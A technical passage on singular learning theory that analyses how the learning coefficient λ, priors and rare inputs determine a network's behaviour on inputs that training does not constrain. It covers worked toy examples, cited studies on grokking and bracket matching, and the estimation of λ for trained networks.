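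The area of the near-optimal region is about 72ε/δ⁴, so reducing δ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the area by 10,000 without changing the exponent of ε. But that exponent can look wrong when the tolerance ε is realistic. If δ = 0.1 and neither parameter can deviate by more than 1, then for ε between roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³ the region is a strip running the full length of the u₂ range. Its area grows like √ε, as if λ were ½.

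In a polynomial model that contains all lower powers, the curvature for the coefficient of x^k is proportional to δ^(2k), so at δ = 0.1 each higher power needs more than a hundred times as much data as the one before. The same powers of x appear in a tanh network's series around zero, although the network is not a polynomial model.

### Discrete inputs

Continuation needs an open region, which a finite set of inputs does not contain. Kurumadani notes that discrete input distributions need separate treatment, and the four-unit tanh network shows why. With the same parameter setting but x = 1 as the only input, K is a single square and the local coefficient is ½. With x = 1 and x = 2, the coefficient is 1, because the first unit's two weights have linearly independent effects on the outputs at these two inputs. When x = 3 is added and the first two squares are eliminated, the third difference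 behaves like a multiple of a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the outgoing and incoming weights of the three idle units. Its square has coefficient ½, which brings the total to 3/2. More points can raise the coefficient further, but never above the full interval's 11/6, since widening the inputs cannot lower λ. Some finite set of points reaches 11/6 because the ideal has finitely many generators.

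This also matters when computing λ from the loss on a fixed training set. The set is finite even if its examples came from a continuous range, and a large network can have more parameters than the set has examples. In that case, λ can be lower on the training set than on the distribution the examples came from.

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, and the later layers may well be analytic in that vector, but the training inputs are still isolated points. Correct outputs on one set of token sequences therefore do not force correct outputs on another.

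*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies a task of this type, in which a network learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p from a random subset of the p² possible pairs. The input for each pair is a vector x of length 2p with two ones and zeros elsewhere. The hidden units square their inputs, so each output is a quadratic form xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q.

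The values of a quadratic form on any open region determine Q completely, but its values on these inputs do not. For p = 5, Q has 55 free entries and there are only 25 pairs, so even the complete addition table leaves Q undetermined. A network trained on only some of the pairs can also be right on all of those and wrong on the rest. Such networks often memorize the training pairs first and start to get the other pairs right only much later, a pattern called grokking. Cullen and colleagues interpret it as a move from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower one.

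If even one feature is discrete, functions that agree on all the training inputs can differ elsewhere. Let f = w₁x + w₂sx, where s is a flag that is always 0 in training but can be 1 later. The training inputs don't constrain w₂, however wide the range of x, so λ is ½. Adding training inputs with s = 1 raises λ to 1.

### Inputs confined to a surface

Continuous inputs can also fail to fill an open region because their coordinates obey an exact relation. Suppose that in the coin example x₁ and x₂ measure how close the agent gets to the coin and to the wall, on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the coin lies against the wall, the two features are equal, so the inputs fill only a line segment in the plane. λ is still ½, as it was with two inputs.

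If the coin's distance from the wall varies at all, the inputs spread into a thin open strip around that segment and λ becomes 1. For instance, suppose x₂ differs from x₁ by independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. This adds ½ · 0.0001 · w₂² to K. The coin and wall settings differ by 1 in w₂, and it takes about 10,000 examples to reduce the standard deviation of w₂ to 1. With a smaller training set, the two settings would be hard to tell apart, even though λ is 1.

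Two analytic functions that agree on a patch of a connected analytic surface agree on the whole surface, but they may differ off it. Whether restricting the training inputs to a surface lowers λ depends on the model. If the inputs lie on the unit circle, the model w₁x₁ + w₂(x₁² + x₂² − 1) has a free parameter w₂, because the bracket is zero on the circle. Scaling inputs to length one puts them on such a surface. The linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has λ = 1 whether the inputs fill an arc of the circle or an open region, because it vanishes on a whole arc only when both weights are zero.

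### ReLU units

A ReLU unit has a corner where it switches on, and analytic continuation cannot extend agreement past it. Take f = a · max(0, x − b) with a = 1 and b = 2, and let f₀ be the unit's output at these values. On [0,1] the unit outputs zero, and it still does after any small change to a or b. K is therefore zero on a neighbourhood of this parameter setting, so the volume V(ε) does not shrink as ε → 0 and the local coefficient is 0. This holds for any value of a, so a unit that adds 0 to λ in training can have an arbitrarily large effect on inputs above 2.

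On [0,3] the unit is active for a third of the inputs. Write α = a − 1 and β = b − 2. To second order,

K ≈ ⅙(⅓α² − αβ + β²).

This is positive definite, so the unit now adds 1 to λ. K is not analytic here, because for α = 0 it equals ⅙(β² − ⅓β³) when β is negative and ⅙(β² − ⅔β³) when β is positive. The volume law still holds, because K is comparable to α² + β² near the true parameter.

Functions that agree on the training inputs can also differ elsewhere when some units are active on the whole training range. On [3,4], two units with a = 1 that switch on at 1 and 2 are both linear, so only the slope and intercept of their sum affect the output. The loss then behaves locally like a sum of two squares, and λ = 1. On [0,4], both corners lie inside the range, so all four parameters have independent effects and λ = 2.

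If an analytic function replaces ReLU, the theorem applies again, but the change may make no practical difference. One example is a GELU-like unit with a sharp bend, a(x − b)Φ(10(x − b)), again with a = 1 and b = 2. It is analytic, so λ is 1 on [0,1] as well as on [0,3]. Yet its output on [0,1] stays below 10⁻²³ in magnitude, and learning a to within one unit would take more than 10⁴⁶ examples. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding this output to a number near 1 does not change the stored result.

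### A checklist

Before computing λ on a second set of inputs, work through these questions in order.

1. Does some parameter setting reproduce f₀ on both sets? If f₀ gives the intended labels, test the fit on the wider set first.
2. Is every operation in the network analytic in its inputs and parameters? Tanh, GELU, swish and softmax are. ReLU, max-pooling, rounding and hard routing between sub-networks are not. For ReLU networks, list the units that never switch on in training and those that never switch off, and check whether the new inputs change either list.
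3. Do the training inputs fill an open region? Look for discrete features, features that never vary, and exact relations such as a fixed length or a fixed sum. If the inputs lie on a surface, ask whether changing the parameters can alter the outputs off the surface while leaving them the same on it.
4. If the answer to all three is yes, and both sets are bounded and fill open regions of the same connected space, the exact λ cannot differ. Compare curvatures instead. Where the number of examples times the curvature in some direction is well below 1, the data have not pinned down a unit change in that direction, whatever λ is.

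## Comparing two functions that agree on every training input

Several functions can agree on every training input but behave differently on new ones, and training can end at any of them. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a model can still complete it so that it obeys the first rule. The transformer did this for an average of 43.7% of such prompts over 20 runs. Two more models, trained with an extra loss term on helpful or misleading data, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates.

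Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, which make a learner favour some functions that fit the data over others. A preference for low λ is one possible bias. Two functions that agree on every training input have the same loss on every training sample. The first term of the free energy formula is therefore the same for both, so their free energies can differ only in the λ log n term, the multiplicity term and the remainder.

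This cancellation requires the two functions to agree on every training input. If they disagree on some inputs but have the same expected loss, their total losses on a sample of n examples typically differ by order √n, which produces Nagayasu and Watanabe's −μ√n term. That term does not arise for the coin and wall scores, which give all training data the same probability.

Whether λ can separate two such functions depends on where their parameters lie in the set of true parameters.

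### Two functions on one smooth piece

In the coin example, the loss rises in the same way around every point on the line of true parameters, so the LLC is ½ at every one of these points. They include the coin setting (1,0), the wall setting (0,1), and (5,−4), which heavily rewards the coin and penalises the wall.

We can compare them by coding "reached" as 1 and "not reached" as −1. The training inputs are then (1,1) and (−1,−1), and reaching the coin but not the wall is (1,−1). The score for that last input is w₁ − w₂, which is 1 for the coin setting, −1 for the wall setting and 9 for (5,−4).

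Suppose the prior makes w₁ and w₂ independent standard normal variables. Their sum and difference are then independent, and the training data carry information only about the sum. The posterior for w₁ − w₂ is therefore the same as the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, however many training examples there are.

The difference in posterior weight between these functions therefore comes from the prior rather than from λ. The prior density is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2), so it is the same at the coin and wall settings and e²⁰ (about 500 million) times higher there than at (5,−4). This gives a free energy difference of 20, which stays the same as n grows. Lowering λ by ½ would give the same advantage only at about 2 × 10¹⁷ examples.

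The posterior for the score on (1,−1) depends on the prior. If w₂ has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the posterior settles at a mean of 0.98 with standard deviation 0.2, close to the coin setting. If w₁ has the narrow prior instead, the mean is −0.98, close to the wall setting. The learning coefficient λ is ½ in both cases.

In gradient descent, the starting point plays a similar role. On both training inputs, the gradient of the loss is a multiple of (1,1), so every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. A run that starts at (0,0) ends at (½,½), and one that starts at (0.8,0) ends at (0.9,0.1). Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks the difference, so both runs end close to (½,½).

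Smoothness alone does not guarantee equal coefficients. Take f = w₁²x₁ + w₁w₂²x₂ + w₂x₃ with f₀ = 0, and let x₁ and x₂ vary independently in training while x₃ is always 0. K is comparable to w₁⁴ + w₁²w₂⁴, so the true parameters form the line w₁ = 0. The LLC is ½ at every point of this line except the origin, where it is ⅜. The functions on the line differ only in their response w₂x₃ to the new feature. Because the LLC is lowest at the origin, the posterior concentrates around the function that does not depend on x₃. That function's advantage grows only like n^⅛, which is about 3 at n = 10,000.

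One can rule this out by checking that every point of the piece has as many linearly independent derivatives ∂f/∂wⱼ on the training inputs as there are directions leading off the piece. λ is then the same throughout. The coin line meets this condition, with one direction and one independent derivative. The example with x₃ fails it at the origin, where the one derivative that matters, w₂²x₂, is zero.

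### Dead pixels

The same thing happens in networks with many weights. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over parameter settings drawn from the posterior. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are zero in every image, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect the output in training. These weights contribute nothing to λ, and if the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior equals their prior.

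Izmailov and colleagues extend this to any exact linear relation among the inputs, assuming independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first-layer weights and biases. The relation determines one combination of the weights into each hidden unit, and the posterior for that combination equals its prior. In the coin example, the relation x₁ = x₂ gives the combination w₁ − w₂. They checked the prediction by sampling weights for networks trained on MNIST. The sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly along directions in which the images barely vary.

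This can greatly reduce accuracy when the inputs change. On CIFAR10 images with the strongest level of pixelation, a Bayesian ResNet-20 classified 44% correctly, while a network with a single weight setting, trained to maximise the posterior density, classified 69% correctly. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points. Maximising the density sets the idle weights to zero, where a Gaussian prior peaks, so input changes along the corresponding directions don't affect the single network's output.

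In a linear model such as the coin example, random idle weights cancel out on average, and the Bayesian mean prediction matches the prediction from the single best setting. These weights don't cancel out behind a ReLU unit, because it sets only negative values to zero. Averaging over the posterior takes a lot of compute, so the paper's experiments use small networks. But a weight with no effect on the training outputs keeps its prior distribution in a network of any size, provided the prior makes it independent of the other weights.

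### Two functions on different pieces

The set of true parameters can also consist of several pieces with different coefficients. A model with three parameters, u, v₁ and v₂, shows what follows from this. Let

f = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) + x₃h(u,v),

where h is some function of the parameters that we can choose later, and let f₀ = 0. In training x₃ is always 0, while x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Then

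K = ½u²(v₁² + v₂²).

The first part of f is a linear network with one hidden unit. Its output is zero if the outgoing weight u is zero or if both incoming weights are. The true parameters therefore form the plane u = 0 and the line v₁ = v₂ = 0.

On the plane, away from the origin, K behaves like a multiple of u², so the LLC is ½. On the line, away from the origin, K behaves like a multiple of v₁² + v₂², so the LLC is 1. The plane and the line meet at the origin, where the product rule gives an LLC of ½. A path through the origin connects them without raising the loss, so two trained networks can have different LLCs even if a path of zero loss connects them.

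The two coefficients differ by ½, so the posterior odds in favour of the plane grow like √n. At n = 10,000, they are about 100 to 1, up to constants.

For a standard normal prior we can work out the constants. If we replace the loss on the sample by its average and integrate over v₁ and v₂, the posterior density of u is proportional to

exp(−u²/2) / (1 + nu²).

Settings with |u| > ½ fit the data only if v₁ and v₂ are close to zero, so they represent the line. At n = 10,000 they account for about 0.6% of the posterior, or odds of 156 to 1 against them. At n = 1,000,000 the odds are about 1,580 to 1, close to the predicted tenfold rise.

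So far h has not mattered, because x₃ = 0 removes it from K. Now suppose x₃ varies after training, and take h = u first. The function is still zero for every x₃ on the plane u = 0, but on the line it becomes ux₃. The posterior favours the plane, so the new feature mostly has little effect on the output. At n = 10,000 and input (0,0,1), half of the posterior gives an output within about 0.01 of zero.

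Suppose instead that h = v₁² + v₂². Functions on the line now stay at zero, and those on the plane have slope v₁² + v₂² in x₃. The posterior odds are still 156 to 1 in favour of the plane, because the training loss is the same function of the parameters as before. But at input (0,0,1) the output has a mean of about 1 and a median of about 0.45. The same preference for low λ makes the output depend on x₃ in this learner but not in the earlier one.

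λ therefore affects behaviour on the new inputs without measuring how complex that behaviour is. To measure the complexity, we need to include varying values of x₃ in the loss and use each function's own outputs as the reference:

| h | Piece, away from the origin | Response to x₃ | λ on training inputs | λ when x₃ also varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | plane | none | ½ | ½ |
| u | line | ux₃ | 1 | 3/2 |
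| v₁² + v₂² | plane | (v₁² + v₂²)x₃ | ½ | 1 |
| v₁² + v₂² | line | none | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, the function that training favoured also has the lower coefficient on the wider inputs. In the second model, the two local values are equal on the wider inputs, but the LLC of the zero function at the origin is ¾, so its global coefficient is lower than that of any function that responds to x₃. Training in this model therefore favoured the function that is more complex on the wider inputs.

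### When the remainder outweighs λ

The odds of 156 to 1 also depend on the prior. Suppose the prior for u is centred at 4 instead of 0, still with standard deviation 1. Values of u near zero are then rare under the prior, so at n = 10,000 the odds reverse to about 2 to 1 in favour of the settings with |u| > ½. The odds are even at about n = 37,000 and about 5 to 1 in favour of the plane at n = 1,000,000.

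*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the term "local phase transition" for this kind of switch, where two regions change places in the order of their free energies at some critical sample size. Here both regions fit the training data perfectly, and the switch happens because λ log n overtakes a constant.

*Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to finding a program that fits given data, says the lower-order terms should matter there as well. It describes λ as only a starting point for the theory. In a real network, the constant depends on the prior and the exact shape of the near-optimal region, and both are hard to calculate. A small difference in λ is therefore weak evidence about which of two functions the posterior favours at a particular n.

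### Bracket matching

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested the preference for low λ on transformers that classify bracket sequences as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested sequences, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The omitted sequences are the separating inputs, and accuracy on them is near 1 for a network that follows Nested and near 0 for one that follows Equal-Count.

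Wang and Murfet aimed to change which rule training produces without using any input that separates the two rules. For networks of both types, they estimated how giving a training example more weight would change the LLC. They then generated more sequences of the two kinds whose effects differed most between the types, and added them to the training data. Both rules reject these sequences. One kind, "almost nested", is correct apart from an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. The other, "almost equal", has one extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and its closing brackets tend to appear before there are opening brackets to match them.

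Adding the almost nested sequences substantially raised the estimated LLC of Nested networks but barely raised that of Equal-Count networks. All 100 networks trained on these data learned Equal-Count, with a mean accuracy of 0.004 on the separating inputs, compared with 0.310 for the original data. Adding the almost equal sequences raised that accuracy to 0.497. Wang and Murfet had expected these sequences to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks, but the estimates fell for all networks. They fell most for Nested networks, so the comparison still shifted towards Nested.

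The retraining results are good evidence that training data on which two rules agree can influence which of them a network learns, but they are weaker evidence about the exact λ. Adding inputs cannot lower the exact coefficient at a true parameter, and giving more weight to inputs already in the support cannot change it, so the fall in the estimates must have another cause. Possible causes include constants that affect estimates at finite n and an imperfect fit to the labels. Wang and Murfet suggest that their additions were too large for a method that assumes infinitesimal changes to the data. They also note that applying the Bayesian argument to gradient descent remains a hypothesis.

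### The error on new inputs

A Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is about λ/n if the inputs come from the training distribution. In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues analysed this error for large n when the test data come from a different distribution, and proved an upper bound on it under very general conditions. They also found that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the distribution stays the same, become important when it changes.

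*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) restates an identity that helps explain why. The expected loss on the next example equals the expected free energy of n + 1 examples minus that of n examples. If all the examples come from one distribution, the λ log n term in the free energy contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n, to this difference. A constant term cancels, and a term of the form d/n contributes only at order 1/n².

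If the last example comes from a different input distribution, the first free energy describes a mixed sample, so its constant and 1/n term can differ from those of the second. A difference between the 1/n terms is of the same order as λ/n, and a difference between the constants leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows.

The coin example has such a constant. With the standard normal prior and noise variance 1, the learner's prediction for the input (1,−1) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. The correct distribution has mean 1 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

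½(log 3 + 2/3 − 1) ≈ 0.38,

and more training data do not reduce it. On the training inputs, the error at n = 10,000 is about 0.00005. With the narrow prior on w₂, the error on (1,−1) is about 0.0006, and with the narrow prior on w₁ it is about 1.9. λ is ½ for all three priors, so it tells us nothing about which of these errors to expect.

Suppose the new distribution changes only how often the training inputs occur, and no input is more than M times as probable in use as in training. Because the error is an average of nonnegative divergences, it is at most M times the error under the training distribution, or about Mλ/n. For example, suppose (1,1) makes up 90% of the training inputs and (1,0) the other 10%, so that λ = 1, and each makes up half of the inputs in use. Then M = 5, so the bound is 5/n, while the error is about 2.8/n. The bound does not apply when the inputs in use include a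 separating input that never occurs in training, because no finite M exists.

Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a variant of the free energy (or stochastic complexity) for choosing a model and its hyperparameters for a particular change of distribution. In a follow-up, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*, Yamazaki and Watanabe (2008) report experiments with singular models that support the theory. They add that the model's basis function, the building block from which it assembles its output, is important in some cases. The two choices of h above have a comparable effect, since they change the response to new inputs without changing the training loss.

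Another option is to base the prior on the training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues propose a Gaussian prior for the first layer whose variance is very small along directions in which the inputs do not vary. This prior made their Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on corrupted images, though the single network remained better on some corruptions. The prior works well for dead pixels because the intended function ignores them. In the coin example, such a prior keeps w₁ − w₂ close to zero, so the learner confidently scores (1,−1) at 0 when the correct score is 1. The error is then 0.5, compared with 0.38 under the standard normal prior.

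## Allowing for inputs that are rare but not absent

When the reference function is realizable, an input with probability one in a million affects λ as much as a common one. But a training set of 100,000 examples will omit that input about 90% of the time, in which case training cannot depend on it. To use λ at a real sample size, we need to know how large n must be before a rare input starts to matter.

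### The effective coefficient

Take the coin example with the features again coded as 1 and −1. Let a fraction 1 − α of the training inputs be (1,1) and the remaining fraction α be the separating input (1,−1). Write s = w₁ + w₂ − 1 and t = w₁ − w₂ − 1 for the model's errors on these two inputs. Then

K = ½(1−α)s² + ½αt².

The errors s and t are just another pair of coordinates for the weights, and we can give each a standard normal prior. If we again replace the loss on the sample by its average, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nK) times the prior. The integral splits into two Gaussian integrals, so

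F(n) = ½ log(1 + n(1−α)) + ½ log(1 + nα).

For large n, F grows like λ log n, so λ is the slope of F plotted against log n. That slope also exists at finite n, where it equals n·dF/dn:

λ_eff(n) = ½ · n(1−α)/(1 + n(1−α)) + ½ · nα/(1 + nα).

We can call this the effective coefficient. It equals n times the average excess loss under the posterior, which is what sampling methods try to measure. For α = 0.001 it takes these values:

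| n | Expected number of separating inputs | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.995 |

The common input contributes nearly its full ½ from the start. The rare input contributes half of its ½ at n = 1/α, when a sample contains one separating input on average. Its contribution grows gradually, from 10% of its final value at n = 1/(9α) to 90% at n = 9/α. As a working rule, a separating input begins to matter at n ≈ 1/α. If α is one in a million, the effective coefficient at n = 100,000 is still about 0.55.

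Chance also matters near the threshold. About 37% of samples of size 1/α contain no separating input, and for those samples the posterior for t equals the prior. At n = 3/α, the share of samples with no separating input falls to 5%.

The rule assumes that the error t is typically about as large as the noise. If the noise has variance v and the prior for t has variance τ², then nατ²/v replaces nα. It therefore takes a hundred times as much data to tell apart two functions that differ on the rare input by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation as it does when they differ by a full standard deviation. The cubic term on a short interval behaved the same way, with its small curvature in place of α.

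All of this describes a Bayesian learner, and Levine's open question about gradient descent applies here too. In this example, at least, gradient descent has a similar threshold, measured in training steps. Each step on the average loss with learning rate η multiplies t by 1 − 2ηα. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.001, halving s takes about three steps and halving t takes about 3,500.

### Near the threshold

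The effective coefficient can exceed its limit, λ. If we move the centre of the prior to the wall setting, where s = 0 and t = −2, and keep the standard deviations at 1, the effective coefficient increases by 2nα/(1 + nα)². At α = 0.001 and n = 1,000 the total is 1.25, although λ is 1. The excess arises because the data must outweigh a prior centred on the wrong function. It has almost disappeared by n = 100,000.

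Networks can behave similarly. Suppose a network needs one of its hidden units only on inputs with total probability α. Without that unit, the network computes a simpler function, whose parameters are singular because the unit's weights can then vary to some extent without changing the function. The simpler function has an excess loss of order α. When n is much smaller than 1/α, the data give little evidence against it, and when n is much larger, they rule it out. When n is close to 1/α, the true function lies at a distance of about 1/n from the singular ones.

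Watanabe and Amari (2003) analysed this intermediate case in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*. They assume that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the singular ones is proportional to 1/n, and compare the Bayesian generalization error with that of a corresponding regular model. If the parameter from the inputs to the hidden units has dimension three or less, the singular model's error is larger than the regular model's in some region of true parameters. If the dimension is greater than three, the singular model's error is smaller for every true distribution. So a small network can lose the advantage of being singular when the true function is close to a singularity but not on it, and the error in this range may not lie between the values for the narrow and the wide set of inputs.

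### Many rare inputs at once

Some rare inputs in text are much rarer than others, so there may be no single sample size at which they all start to affect the effective coefficient. For example, a lookup table might have one parameter for each of 50,000 tokens, where the i-th most common token has a probability αᵢ proportional to 1/i. With standard normal priors and noise of variance 1, λ is 25,000, half the number of parameters. Summing ½ · nαᵢ/(1 + nαᵢ) over all tokens gives an effective coefficient of about 1,800 at n = 10,000 and about 19,800 at n = 1,000,000. Only 877 tokens have a probability above one in 10,000, so at n = 10,000 most of the total comes from rarer tokens that each add a little.

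In a real language model many inputs share parameters, and we need a way to group them. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) groups them with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The matrix has one column for each context x of k tokens and one row for each continuation y of l tokens. Each entry is the conditional probability q(y|x) multiplied by √q(x), so that common contexts count for more. Each pattern, or "mode", pairs a weighted set of contexts with a weighted set of continuations, and its singular value gives its strength.

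The simplest mode is what Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram, in which x is always followed by y and y never follows anything else. Its strength is its singular value, √q(x), so a bigram with probability one in a million has strength 0.001. If several contexts all lead to the same y, and no others do, they form one mode whose strength is the square root of their total probability. (Chen and Murfet's formula for this case has an extra factor of the square root of the number of contexts, which cannot hold in general because the squares of the singular values add up to at most 1.) A mode can therefore be strong even if each of its contexts is rare. For the same reason, the α in the 1/α rule should be the total probability of all the inputs that constrain the same direction in parameter space.

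Chen and Murfet also computed modes for the Pile, a large collection of text. For single tokens, the strongest mode pairs words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma. Another pairs "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with "to", and a third closes brackets. They did not normalise the columns of the matrix from which they computed these modes, so their singular values are not on the same scale as those in the theory.

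They remove the weak patterns by keeping only the modes above a chosen cutoff. The *effective true distribution* is whichever probability distribution built from these modes has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The truncation changes the rule q(y|x) but not the input distribution q(x). A rare context still occurs, but the answer that counts as correct for it is now the one implied by the stronger patterns.

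They then ask whether an LLC estimate would notice the change. The standard estimator adds noise to gradient descent, pulls the parameters back towards w\* with strength γ, and multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, where β is an adjustable factor called the inverse temperature. Chen and Murfet compare two runs with the same starting point and the same noise, one using the original distribution and the other the truncated one. Suppose that, throughout the region the runs visit, the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by at most about

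nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Here Q limits how steep the loss is and M limits how fast its gradient changes. Experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If a one-in-a-million pattern involves log-probabilities of magnitude about 10, removing it changes the loss by roughly 10⁻⁵, and the last term is about 0.0002. The estimate cannot detect such a pattern, however many examples the model was trained on.

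For an estimate, the threshold is nβ ≈ 1/α rather than n ≈ 1/α. In the coin example, with α = 0.001, nβ = 10 and a pull as strong as the standard normal prior, the estimate would be 0.46, of which the rare input contributes 0.005. Chen and Murfet call β a "resolution dial" because raising it brings rarer bigrams into the estimate.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. It requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at these settings. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but they cite a value of about 150 for the largest curvature of a trained ResNet. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120. The proof also needs large batches, whereas the method normally uses small ones. The case for a small B is a plausibility argument that treats every weak mode as an absolute bigram. The theorem gives a good reason why an estimate might miss weak patterns, but it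 does not show which ones a particular estimate has missed.

The same idea may explain why the estimates work for language models, even though in theory w\* should be a local minimum of the loss and a language model's final parameters probably are not one. They may be closer to a minimum of the truncated loss, which contains only the patterns the model has learned. Chen and Murfet consider this more reasonable, but don't claim to have settled it.

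### Learning the zero function

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the measured coefficient normally differs greatly from its infinite-data limit. He accepts that free energy governs Bayesian generalization and that the estimator measures the size of the low-loss region at a given tolerance. But he objects to interpreting the estimate as the exponent of a singularity, except in very small models or certain highly symmetric ones.

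His example is a network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units without biases,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

which has to learn the function f₀ = 0 from normally distributed inputs. Expanding f in Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal under this input distribution, turns the average loss into a sum of squared coefficients. These squares fall off roughly like e^(−π√k) with the degree k, and the even ones are zero because tanh is an odd function. A coefficient whose square is far below 1/n has almost no effect on the posterior. The effective coefficient is therefore at most about half the number of coefficients that still matter, which is around 10 at n = 1,000,000.

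Vaintrob put the limiting value of λ at 64, since setting all the outgoing weights to zero leaves 128 incoming weights free. Reaching 64 would require all of the first 128 odd coefficients to matter, which would require n to be about 10²². He also sampled the posterior at different values of n and found that the estimate grew roughly with the square of log n, as he had predicted. He warns, however, that this sampling is unreliable at low temperatures (high β).

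In the discussion of the post, Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out that the true λ is far below 64. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) reprints the exact formula for this network, which gives λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. Watanabe's inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, but this should not affect the exponent, since both distributions cover an interval around zero.

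We can recover the number by letting the incoming weights shrink as well. In powers of x, the coefficient of x^(2p−1) is proportional to

g_p = a₁b₁^(2p−1) + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈^(2p−1).

For an excess loss below 1/n, each g_p has to be below about n^(−½). Restricting all 128 incoming weights to a size of at most n^(−1/46) reduces the volume by a factor n^(−128/46) and makes g_p small enough for every p ≥ 12. Making each of the first eleven g_p small enough reduces the volume by a further factor n^(−(½ − (2p−1)/46)). Together these factors give n^(−260/46), since 128/46 + 11/2 − 121/46 = 260/46.

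Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the basic problem remained. Redoing his count shows that an effective coefficient of 5.65 requires only 11 or 12 odd Hermite coefficients to matter, which happens at n of a few million instead of 10²². A tanh network of this kind with H units needs about √H coefficients to matter, so n has to be at least about e^(4.4·H^¼). For 10,000 units that is about 2 × 10¹⁹. A wide network of this type therefore can't reach the limit in practice, but his own example doesn't show this. Even at n = 1,000,000, though, the factor n^(−1/46) is 0.74, so the incoming weights that the derivation treats as small are hardly small yet.

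Gerraty also replied that the amount of data needed to reach the limit need not grow with the width. In a linear network with one input and one output, the loss for the zero function is proportional to (a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)², and λ is ½ for every H. With standard normal priors, the sum in brackets has standard deviation √H, so a wider network reaches the limit with fewer examples. Gerraty cited Aoyagi as showing that the coefficients of networks with a softmax output, and of some ReLU networks, also don't depend on the width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. The amount of data needed therefore has to be worked out for each architecture.

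An earlier post by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, objects more broadly that almost any small modelling error or noise removes a singularity, so the true infinite-data limit is usually that of a regular model. The post adds that, in the worst case, guaranteeing the singular prediction takes a number of samples exponential in some power of the parameter count. But a small modelling error that adds δ to the loss of the singular function is hard to detect until n is about 1/δ. A singular model can therefore describe the learner when n is well below 1/δ, even though it gives the wrong infinite-data limit.

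Watanabe (2026) defends the role of singularities in wide networks by comparing two ways of learning the zero function. If the incoming weights are random and frozen, the model is regular, and with H hidden units and one output its error approaches H/(2n). For 128 units the error is 64/n, so Vaintrob's figure of 64 is the correct coefficient for the frozen network. Training the incoming weights as well doubles the number of trained parameters but lowers the coefficient to 5.65. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the error is about 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most about 13,737/n for the fully trained one.

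These results assume that n is much larger than the width, so they don't answer the objection about finite data. Watanabe's proof for the frozen network even contains the finite-n effect. Before the limit, its leading term for n times the error is the average of

½ · [nν₁/(1 + nν₁) + … + nν_H/(1 + nν_H)],

where the ν's are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the hidden units' outputs. This is the effective coefficient from the coin example with ν in place of α, and an eigenvalue far below 1/n contributes almost nothing.

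## Estimating the coefficient of a trained network on chosen inputs

We cannot work out λ by hand for a large network. Instead, we can sample parameter settings near the trained one and measure how much the loss rises. The estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed is

λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here w\* is the trained setting and Lₙ is the average loss on n examples. E is an average over settings w sampled with a density proportional to

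exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²).

The first term in the exponent favours settings with low loss, and the second keeps the samples near w\*. The n examples don't have to be training examples, so we can estimate the coefficient on any inputs we choose.

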